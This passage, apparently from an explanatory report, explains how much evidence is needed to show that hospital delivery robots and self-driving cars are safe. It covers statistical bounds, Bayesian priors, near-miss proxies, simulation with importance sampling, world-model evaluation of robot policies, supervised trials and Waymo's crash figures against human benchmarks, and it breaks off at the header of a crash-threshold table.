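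They also give a useful rule for judging a record with no failures. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for some time without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without one. A hospital with one failure-free year and no other evidence has an even chance of one more such year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one and say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests leave doubt about whether the test equipment simulates operation accurately and detects every failure.

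They also point out that society can openly decide to accept more risk in a system's early years by setting a less demanding requirement. The hospital developer could start with a target of one serious injury in a million hours, which 15 hospitals with fleets of the same size could support with a year of operation without a serious injury. That target would be easier to defend than the stricter one with evidence too weak to support it.

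### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use what the developer knows before the robots enter service. The assessor first gives each possible injury rate a probability, and these probabilities together are called the prior. The assessor then adjusts them according to how well each rate fits the operating record. A record with few or no injuries is weak evidence, so the result depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers could defend a probability for every possible rate.

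Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), that part is a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the developer wants to claim. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

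With no events, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above the claimed limit, because robots barely worse than the limit are the hardest to tell from good ones. After T clean hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Suppose the hospital developer wants to claim that its robots cause at most one serious injury in 10 million hours, and designed them for one in 100 million. The hours of operation needed to support the claim with 95% confidence depend on how sure the assessor was at the start that the robots met the design goal.

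| Prior confidence in the goal | Injury-free hours needed | Years of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 286 |
| 50% | 33 million | 164 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 42 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

The danger is that an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no operation at all, as the last row shows. For road vehicles, the required distance also falls as prior confidence rises. Zhao and colleagues calculate that RAND's comparison with human drivers takes 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. RAND's own figure is 275 million.

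The argument therefore depends on what could justify a figure like 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety channels that don't use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by established methods. On the hospital robot, one such channel could be a laser scanner wired directly to the brakes. It would give good reason for confidence about people the scanner can detect, but not about an infusion line above its beam.

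A developer's track record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula under which an observer with no initial opinion, having seen n successes in n projects, should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, and counting each project as a success requires showing that its product meets the reliability goal, which is the same problem the track record was meant to help solve.

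The result becomes even more sensitive to the prior after an accident. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that the best rate any car could achieve is one death in 10^15 miles. Cars that good would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence against the favourable part of the prior. If the best achievable rate were one death in 10^12 miles, the same formula would require about 2.2 billion miles.

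Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of operation a reliability claim needs, but only if it would persuade a sceptic. The conservative method's main advantage is that an assessor can see the figure for θ and ask what justifies it.

### Near misses and other frequent events

Another approach is to count something that happens more often than serious injury. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a system-safety mailing list thread about the RAND study, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags to stop a crash from becoming fatal. He read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

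Bishop's proposal also depends on the mix of crashes staying the same. RAND's figures imply about one death for every 174 reported crashes by human drivers. A driverless car might avoid nearly all low-speed scrapes but occasionally fail to detect a stopped lorry on a freeway. It would then have fewer crashes but more deaths per crash. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians.

Counting near misses, such as a moving robot passing within 20 centimetres of a person, would not by itself lower the hospital's upper limit on the injury rate, even if it recorded 400 a year. To turn near misses into an injury rate, the hospital must know what share of them end in injury. If the fleet has had N near misses and no injuries in T hours, the upper limit on that share is 3/N. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate, N/T, gives 3/T, the same limit the hospital had without counting near misses.

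Near misses therefore add nothing to the claim unless knowledge of the share comes from elsewhere. Physical tests are one source. Suppose the robots bump into 20 people in a year. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit is about 29 a year. If tests with dummies showed that at most one bump in 1,000 would cause a serious injury, the fleet's limit would be about one injury in 7 million hours. One year of operation and a test rig would have brought the developer close to a target that otherwise takes 150 years. (Combining two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence.)

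The same method can also show early that the injury rate is too high. The developer assumes in its safety argument that one collision in 20 causes a fall. If one fall in ten breaks a hip, 20 collisions a year mean a serious injury every ten years, five times the target rate. The hospital could learn this by counting collisions in the first year, long before it could learn it by counting injuries.

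A proxy can stand in for injuries only if it measures events that can lead to the injury that matters. A count of bumps, for example, doesn't measure the risk of containers falling on people's feet. Something other than the robot's own perception also has to record the proxy. A robot that never detects an infusion line logs no near miss when it drives past one, so its near-miss count is lowest where it is most dangerous. Ceiling cameras in a few corridors could show how many near misses the robots fail to log.

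The link between proxy and injury must also hold when the robot changes. An update that makes the robots keep slightly further from people might halve near misses without preventing any collisions with people the software fails to detect. Zhao and colleagues give a similar warning about disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the car, and reject safety claims that extrapolate the trend in these takeovers. A company can reduce disengagements by improving the car or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

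### One program in 100 robots

The fleet's 200,000 hours come from 100 robots that run the same software and so share every fault in it. The bound can still hold if injuries depend on what happens in each corridor, because 100 robots will then expose a shared fault about 100 times as fast as one robot would. Shared software undermines the bound when a single cause affects many robots together.

Suppose a faulty update reaches every robot overnight and injures five people before staff stop the fleet. The zero-event bound then applies to such episodes rather than to individual injuries. A year without an episode would still be consistent with a rate of up to three episodes, or 15 injuries, per year. The fleet's 200,000 hours therefore limit the injury rate only as tightly as 40,000 hours would if injuries were independent.

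The problem is starker with fire alarms. If the hospital has four alarms a year, all 100 robots have to find a recess each time, but a year of operation still shows how the fleet handles only four alarms. Four successes leave a 95% upper limit of 53% on the chance that the next alarm goes badly. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 alarms without trouble, or about 15 years. Buying another 100 robots wouldn't shorten the wait, and it would make the recesses more crowded.

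Repetition also makes the operating hours less informative. The fleet makes a million trips a year, but along the same corridors and past the same doors, and identical software tends to do the same thing in the same place. An input that is hard for one robot is hard for all of them. The hospital learns much more from the first hundred trips past a glass door than from the last hundred. Hours in a different building would provide more evidence, provided that the developer can justify pooling them with the existing hours.

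Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are independent. They model successive runs of one system, but the lesson also applies to separate robots. A long record without failures is consistent with a reliable system, but also with an unreliable one in a long good stretch, tests that are too easy, or failures that nobody notices. A longer record can't distinguish between these explanations, and the confidence that an assessor can justify may eventually fall as the record grows.

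Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a system has no faults and thinks there is a 10% chance that success in one run makes success in the next more likely. In this model, a clean record of any length can't justify more than about 87.5% confidence in the claimed limit. If the system is certain to have faults, as a car's learned driving software is, confidence eventually declines as the clean record grows. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that one success doesn't simply lead to another.

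These results assume the worst case, so they no longer apply if an assessor can rule out the worst-case explanations. More hours of the same kind of operation won't rule them out. The hospital would learn more by checking the robots' logs against an independent camera, holding extra fire drills, and sending some of the robots to wards with different lighting, floors and patients.

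## What simulation and staged tests can show before deployment

Before release, the hospital robot's developer has no service hours to count. It can instead run three kinds of tests, which support different claims: the robot's software in a simulator, the real robot in a mock ward with actors and dummies, or the real robot in the hospital with an attendant who can stop it.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it can support |
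|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The robot's software, a model of the building, and models of how people move | Collisions per simulated trip, and the situations that led to them | The software copes with these situations, or collides at about this rate, if the models are right |
| Mock ward or closed track | The real robot and staged events | Detection distances, stopping distances and contact forces | The machine physically does what the simulator assumes |
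| Supervised operation | The robot, the real building and an attendant | Interventions, false alarms, and how often each condition arises | The other tests covered the conditions found in the building |

### Passing a set of chosen scenarios

In scenario-based testing, the tester sets up a situation, varies a few numbers and records whether the machine handles it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, compare this to a human driving test. In one of their scenarios, another car cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test, and the gap and the difference in speed define each case.

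The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to grade the cases by how hard the following car has to brake. The testers skip cases that need almost no braking and those where no human driver could avoid a crash, and they sample the hardest of the rest most densely.

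One study tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Each case ran three times, and a single collision counted as a failure. Autoware passed 6 of 14 driving skills. It collided 79% of the time with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and less than 3% of the time in unprotected left turns. Both count as failures, so a developer needs the collision rates as well as the pass marks to see how much they differ.

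Passing a test is evidence about untested cases only if similar cases have similar results. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that avoids a collision at one gap and speed will very probably avoid one at slightly different values, though they make this assumption weaker for harder cases. The assumption is reasonable for braking distances but riskier for learned perception, which may fail at a light level between two at which it passed.

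The choice of scenarios also limits the claim. The 14 skills relate to crash types that account for only 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county. Many researchers therefore look for new dangerous situations, which they call corner cases. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies, 87 of which find or generate corner cases. Studies that look for existing weaknesses usually combine a simulator with a search algorithm that keeps changing the situation to bring the vehicle closer to failure.

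This kind of search finds faults to fix but can't produce a crash rate. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the traffic simulator of that name, explains that predefined scenarios don't occur at the same rate in tests as on the road. If the hospital robot hits 10 dummies in 100 staged step-outs, the developer can't calculate collisions per trip without knowing how often people step out like that.

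### Concentrating on rare events

When collisions are rare, simulating ordinary trips and counting the collisions is unlikely to give a useful estimate of the collision rate. The count will most likely be zero, as *Safe Start* (2026) points out, and a count of zero doesn't show how small the rate is.

Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and giving each one less weight. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in the real world and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Each run that ends in a collision counts as p(x)/q(x) of a collision. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard proof that this estimate is right on average.

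Suppose a nurse steps backwards out of a doorway in front of a robot on one trip in 10,000. The robot hits the nurse one time in ten and never hits anyone else, so it averages one collision per 100,000 trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, the developer has a 90% chance of seeing no collisions.

The developer now makes a nurse step out on half of the simulated trips. In 10,000 trips it can expect 5,000 step-outs and 500 collisions. Each collision is weighted by the real probability of a step-out divided by the simulated one, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The 500 collisions therefore count as 0.1 collisions in 10,000 trips, which is the correct rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 50 million trips to be as precise.

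Traffic is harder because every road user makes a new choice at every moment, and the weights multiply with each choice. Liu and colleagues keep this manageable by changing the behaviour of one vehicle at a time. At each step, they consider how often human drivers make each possible manoeuvre and how likely it is to cause a crash. They then make the most dangerous vehicle more aggressive while the others drive normally. Sun and colleagues estimate that such methods reduce the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

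Importance sampling can also find failures that plain random sampling rarely hits. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives the example of a car that follows another. Engineers work out which gaps and speeds are safe, assuming that the car can brake at 8 m/s². If it can brake only at 3 m/s², the crashes lie in a thin band along the edge of the region they judged safe. Halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many runs with plain sampling, but only about twice as many with importance sampling in this example.

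However, the estimate is unbiased only if the altered simulator can still produce every kind of failure, a condition that *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) states explicitly. The assumed real-world probabilities also have to be right. If nurses actually step out on one trip in 1,000, the hospital's estimate is ten times too low. Its standard error is still 4%, and running more simulated trips would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

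### TeraSim's crash rate

Sun and colleagues used this approach to estimate a crash rate for Autoware's planner, the part of the software that decides how the car moves. They ran about 6,000 test episodes in 936 hours on several cloud computers. The planner crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 240 miles. They put the average human driver's rate at 1.86 crashes per million miles, so the planner's rate was about 2,000 times higher.

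The simulator gave the planner the true state of the traffic lights and the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test excluded perception errors such as missed pedestrians, misread lights and objects detected too late. The full system would probably crash more often. In a hospital simulator built this way, the robot would never drive through the infusion line, because the planner would receive the line's position from the simulator.

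A developer can put perception errors back into the simulation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generative model that produces sequences of observation errors leading to collisions. The developer has to check that these failures are realistic and cover the full range of ways the system can fail, so the method still needs good data on real sensor errors.

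TeraSim also found crashes that a list of scenarios could easily miss. In one, Autoware braked to a stop after a car cut in, then pulled away so cautiously that the car behind ran into it. Autoware would have passed a cut-in test that ended when it avoided the first car.

In the 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That ratio was roughly half the earlier one, mostly because the human rate used for comparison rose by 61%, to 3.00 per million miles. Autoware's own estimated rate fell by 28%.

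### Checking the simulator against reality

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the same run in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two harmful effects. When a simulator is less demanding than the real world, real failures never appear in it, which creates false confidence. Faults in the simulator also cause false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems that the machine doesn't have.

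Small errors in a simulator's physics can make an unsafe robot appear safe. If the simulator lets the hospital robot brake at 2 m/s², but worn wheels reduce this to 1.5 m/s², the real robot needs 0.33 metres to stop from 1.0 m/s instead of 0.25. The simulator would record a safe stop for anyone who steps out between 0.25 and 0.33 metres ahead, but the real robot would hit them. The simulated sensors also have to match the real ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on 1080p simulated images that fails when the real camera has a resolution of 800 by 600.

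One way to check a simulation is to compare whole distributions of its results with real records. Liu and colleagues report that human drivers in their simulated Mcity crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records, and that the mix of crash types matches too. This agreement is limited evidence of realism, because their method adjusts the frequency of human errors, such as overlooking a nearby car, until the simulated crashes match the records. Data that played no part in the adjustment, such as near misses in another town, would make a better test. Liu and colleagues also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with the simulated ones.

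Even a simulator that perfectly matched recorded human driving would only show how people drive among other people, and they may behave differently around a car that brakes unusually early. Simulators also often leave out drivers' attempts to avoid a crash once they see it coming, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). This makes simulated collisions too aggressive. A hospital simulator with the same omission would produce too many collisions because its nurses would never jump aside.

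Researchers can also check a simulator by running the same test in simulation and on a real road. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports an experiment in which a car followed the same path in both settings, and researchers compared its steering, distance from the path and sideways acceleration. The paper stresses that the acceptable gap between simulated and real results depends on the task. A simulator that reproduces steering very well could still be useless for testing whether a camera works in rain.

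Many developers use a simple simulator to search for failures and a more detailed one to confirm them. *SimFusion* (2026) re-ran every failure from its simpler simulator in a more detailed one, because the simpler one's results may be unreliable. This removes false alarms but can't reveal failures that the simpler simulator missed, so the developer should also re-run a random sample of the passes in the detailed simulator, and repeat some of the failures and passes on the real machine.

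### What a mock site adds

Tests on a closed track or in a mock ward supply the real measurements. The hospital developer can measure how far the robot travels before it stops, with new and worn wheels, and how hard it presses when it touches a dummy. The developer can then use these measurements to correct the simulator.

Track tests are usually too few to support a general claim about safety. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with its Full Self-Driving software at Mcity on two skills, one involving another vehicle and one involving a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The car passed both at several levels of difficulty. The researchers had limited resources and aimed only to show that the tests work with real cars, so the result is weak evidence of how safely the Tesla drives elsewhere. Tests in a mock ward are also limited, because actors step out on cue and testers cannot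 ask a frail patient to walk in front of a robot.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct the success rate estimated from a large simulation. Suppose a robot opens cupboards successfully in 92% of 10,000 simulated trials. The developer then runs the same 100 trials in the simulator and on the real robot, and gets 90 successes in the simulator and 84 in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points in these trials, so the corrected estimate is 86%.

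The gain in precision depends on how often the simulated and real results agree. If they disagree on 10 of the 100 paired trials, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 140 real trials. That gain is useful, but the estimate is still far less precise than one from 10,000 real trials would be. The correction helps much less with rare injuries, because 100 paired trials will probably contain no injuries, simulated or real, and so can't reveal an error in the simulated injury rate.

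### Comparing robots that follow instructions

The hospital robot's arm is harder to simulate than its wheels because a grasp depends on friction, weight and how a bag of linen folds. Researchers therefore still rely heavily on real trials for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. The software they test, called a policy, is a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

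Most studies run few trials, which support much weaker claims than people expect. By the zero-event bound, a policy that succeeds in all of 50 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence (0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05). If the hospital's robots open cupboards 100,000 times a year, they would fail about 5,800 times at that rate. With 25 successes in 25 trials, the upper limit is 11.3%.

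When engineers compare two policies, chance affects the results of both. Engineers also tend to check results during testing and stop once one policy seems clearly better. If the policies are equally good, an engineer who checks ten times with an ordinary 5% test will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows for repeated checks, so an engineer who sets a maximum number of trials can stop early without raising the error rate. That test handles only success and failure, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to scores for partial progress.

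Sharing evaluation among laboratories addresses a different weakness, that each one tests in only a few scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. Each evaluator ran two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. The project collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking these produced, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all. The paired comparisons came closer to the ranking from all the runs than did a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy.

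*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. It tested five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models on four types of robot, though not every system on every robot. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. The success rate fell from 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest to 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

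Training on the specific task helped a great deal. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of trials on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, no policy completed any of five tasks. Another policy, LingBot-VLA v2, opened a drawer in all 25 trials with one type of arm but failed in every trial at putting a marker in a holder. These results support the hospital developer's plan to permit a short list of tasks and test each one separately.

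Some of the rankings are also less certain than they appear. On a small single-armed robot, the policy GR00T N1.7 came first with 82.4% and π0.5 second with 77.6%, each over 125 trials. The 4.8-point gap is about equal to its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

### Testing inside a learned world model

A cheaper alternative is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's action. The policy acts on the predicted images as if they came from a real camera, and a second AI model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) used this method to repeat the RoboArena evaluation for eight policies. The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and its scores correlated at 0.989 with those on the real leaderboard.

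*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies on the same 90 sessions (540 evaluations). The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and predicted what followed. This tests whether the model can predict the effects of given actions, but the policy cannot react to the predicted images.

These high correlations show that world models can rank policies well, but the models can still get the failure rates wrong. Suppose three policies fail 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and a world model estimates 5%, 10% and 20%. The correlation is 1, even though the model has halved every failure rate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reported slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, a milder bias of the same kind. It used 20 starting positions per task, all from the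 kind of scene the world model was trained on. Such results are good enough for choosing which policy to test on a real robot, but a safety case needs the actual failure rate.

The other weak point is contact between the robot and objects, such as when a container slips or a sleeve gets trapped. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but struggled to simulate this kind of interaction realistically. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used for evaluation should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its ranking and success rate. This is the right standard, but it is much harder to verify than ranking and success rate alone.

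World models let a developer test scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) includes starting scenes altered to provoke unsafe behaviour. But the developer shouldn't train and test a policy in the same world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that one learned model can now be used for both. If that model wrongly predicts that a gripper holds a wet bottle firmly, the policy will learn to grip it too loosely and still pass the test.

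### Completing the task safely

Nearly all of these scores measure whether the robot finished the task, but a robot can finish a task while putting somebody in danger. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robot arms, warns against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. It classifies safety evidence as formal guarantees, statistical support or empirical results, and calls for methods that record unsafe behaviour during tasks that appear to go well.

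Suppose the hospital's developer runs 100 cupboard deliveries and records every time the arm comes too close to a person or presses too hard.

| | No unsafe event | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery completed | 88 | 7 |
| Delivery not completed | 3 | 2 |

The success rate is 95%, but 9% of deliveries include an unsafe event, and most of those count as successes. An update that makes the arm faster could raise both rates. In three of the five failures, the robot did no harm, perhaps because it stopped when it couldn't see the handle. Training the robot to fail less often might remove that caution.

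In RoboColosseum, evaluators may stop a run that could damage the robot or nearby objects, which then counts as a failure with no progress. They ended one policy's drawer test after a single trial and another's microwave test after nine, and scored the remaining trials as zero. This is sensible for a competition, but a safety case needs a separate count of these stops, because a zero could mean either that the robot did nothing or that it was too dangerous to continue.

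### What supervision hides and what it adds

Atreya and colleagues have a specially trained evaluator, whom they compare to the test driver of an autonomous car, try each new policy before they send it to others. The hospital can likewise send an attendant with each robot. The attendant protects people during the trial but makes the accident record hard to interpret.

Suppose 10 robots work for three months with attendants, totaling 5,000 hours. The attendants press the stop button 60 times. The robots have two collisions, both when a porter pushing a bed runs into a robot that an attendant has just stopped unnecessarily. The developer then replays all 60 stops in a simulator to see what the robot would have done without them, and estimates that six prevented a collision.

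The raw record shows two collisions in 5,000 hours, or 80 a year for the whole fleet. Without attendants, the same robots would have had six, or 240 a year, so supervision makes them look safer than they are. If the attendants had prevented only one collision, the raw record would have overstated the danger instead. The developer can't tell which has happened without examining every stop, and the accuracy of the replays depends on how well the simulator models the way the other person would have moved.

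Attendants can also affect the trial without stopping the robot. Staff may give a robot more room when somebody walks beside it, and an attendant may move a trolley out of its way. The attendant often steps in before the robot has to use its own fallback, so the trial rarely tests the fallback. After weeks without trouble, an attendant is also likely to pay less attention and react more slowly, so a robot that rarely fails may get worse supervision than one that fails every day.

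The developer can reduce some of these effects by having attendants follow at a distance, recording every time they help, and filming a few corridors so someone else can judge whether each stop was necessary. It should do this before it starts withdrawing the attendants in stages.

Supervised operation provides much better evidence about conditions in the building than about the accident rate. In 5,000 hours at five trips an hour, the robots make 25,000 trips. If people step backwards out of doorways on one trip in 10,000, as the simulator assumed, the cameras should record two or three cases. If they record 25, the developer should multiply its simulated collision rate by about ten.

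## What fleet records show about crashes and injuries

Once a fleet operates without attendants, its record begins to show how often it injures people. A small fleet may have no injuries, but a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles has many, and the harder task is deciding what to compare them with. Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough data to attempt this comparison at scale, so most of the evidence is about Waymo.

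### How to compare a fleet with people

The analyst counts events that both the fleet's record and the human record would contain, and measures the fleet's exposure, such as miles driven. The analyst then estimates a human benchmark, the rate at which people have the same events in the same places and on the same kinds of road. Dividing the fleet's rate by the benchmark gives a ratio. If a fleet has six injury crashes in 10 million miles where people would have 30, the ratio is 0.2, which means 80% fewer injury crashes.

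The two rates must also use the same unit. When two cars collide, the police record one crash and two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi company counts only its own car. Waymo gives the US figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compared a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make the fleet's crash rate, relative to the US figure, look about three-quarters higher than it is.

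The hospital would have to choose its measure of exposure with similar care. If a robot takes twice as long as a porter to make a delivery, and each injures one person per 100,000 deliveries, the robot has half as many injuries per hour. Injuries per 1,000 deliveries would be a fairer measure, because the hospital needs the same deliveries made however long they take.

### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an early study, covered 7.14 million rider-only miles through October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.80, an 80% reduction. For police-reported crashes of any severity, the rates were 2.1 and 4.68, a 55% reduction.

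Those rates imply only about four injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 20, so one more or one fewer would have changed the estimated reduction by five percentage points. Waymo (2023) gave reductions of 85% and 57% when it announced the first version of the results, slightly larger than those in the accepted paper. Kusano and colleagues sensibly treated the result as one indicator to consider alongside other methods in a safety case.

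A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the record to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. By June 2026, the record had reached 271.3 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

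| Outcome through June 2026 | Expected at human rates | Waymo's count | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. The 95% figure is the least certain, because it rests on three crashes and because Waymo counts a crash in that category only after a police report confirms its severity. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, the crash is listed as "unknown" and isn't counted. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers the record through March, also implies three serious crashes. The fleet therefore seems to have driven about 50 million more miles in three months without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. There may have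 been no serious crashes in those months, or some police reports may have been late.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, and the human fatal-crash rate supports this. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways. At that rate, they would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having that few fatal crashes. If none were fatal, the chance of matching that record would be 0.2%. Waymo could easily publish the number of fatal crashes, which would make the record more informative even before it has enough miles for a firm conclusion.

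### What insurance claims add

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on studies that use a different measure, the number of liability claims. People make these claims when they hold another party responsible for damage or injury. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

The later study covered 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so the age of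 the human fleet explains little of Waymo's advantage.

Claims against Waymo cover only some of its crashes. If a human driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the claim usually goes to that driver's insurer and doesn't appear in Waymo's record. This may be why injury claims show a larger reduction than injury crashes. Claims data are useful mainly because their weaknesses differ from those of police records. They are unaffected by what people tell the police, but they depend on what people claim for, and a company could settle some cases early to avoid bad publicity.

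### The IIHS study

IIHS worked independently of Waymo, although it had to use Waymo's mileage figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of automated vehicles. These described 977 separate incidents across all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers removed those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or happened with a person driving, which left 736.

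The three researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. Agreement between two of them settled most cases, and all three discussed the rest. They judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

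Waymo drove 49.96 million such miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

A count of 64 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average count runs from about 49 to about 82. An average of 49 would produce 64 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 82 would produce 64 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the rate for human drivers.

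The human average is weighted towards Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people in the study drove most. Weighting the four cities' human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192 and the reduction from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities has little effect on the overall reduction.

It matters more for the individual results.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Difference from human rate |
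|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure shows very little because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. (The paper rounds the difference to 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds it to 4%.) In San Francisco the interval runs from 4% to 58% lower, so Waymo could have been slightly or much better there. The weak San Francisco result is partly due to the benchmark.

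### Which crashes count

The largest bias in the raw data makes robotaxis look worse relative to human drivers. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. About 60% of human property-damage crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to NHTSA figures that Waymo cites.

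The 64 crashes came from 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. Moving the threshold changes the conclusion completely.

| What counts as a crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | Against 4.06 for people |
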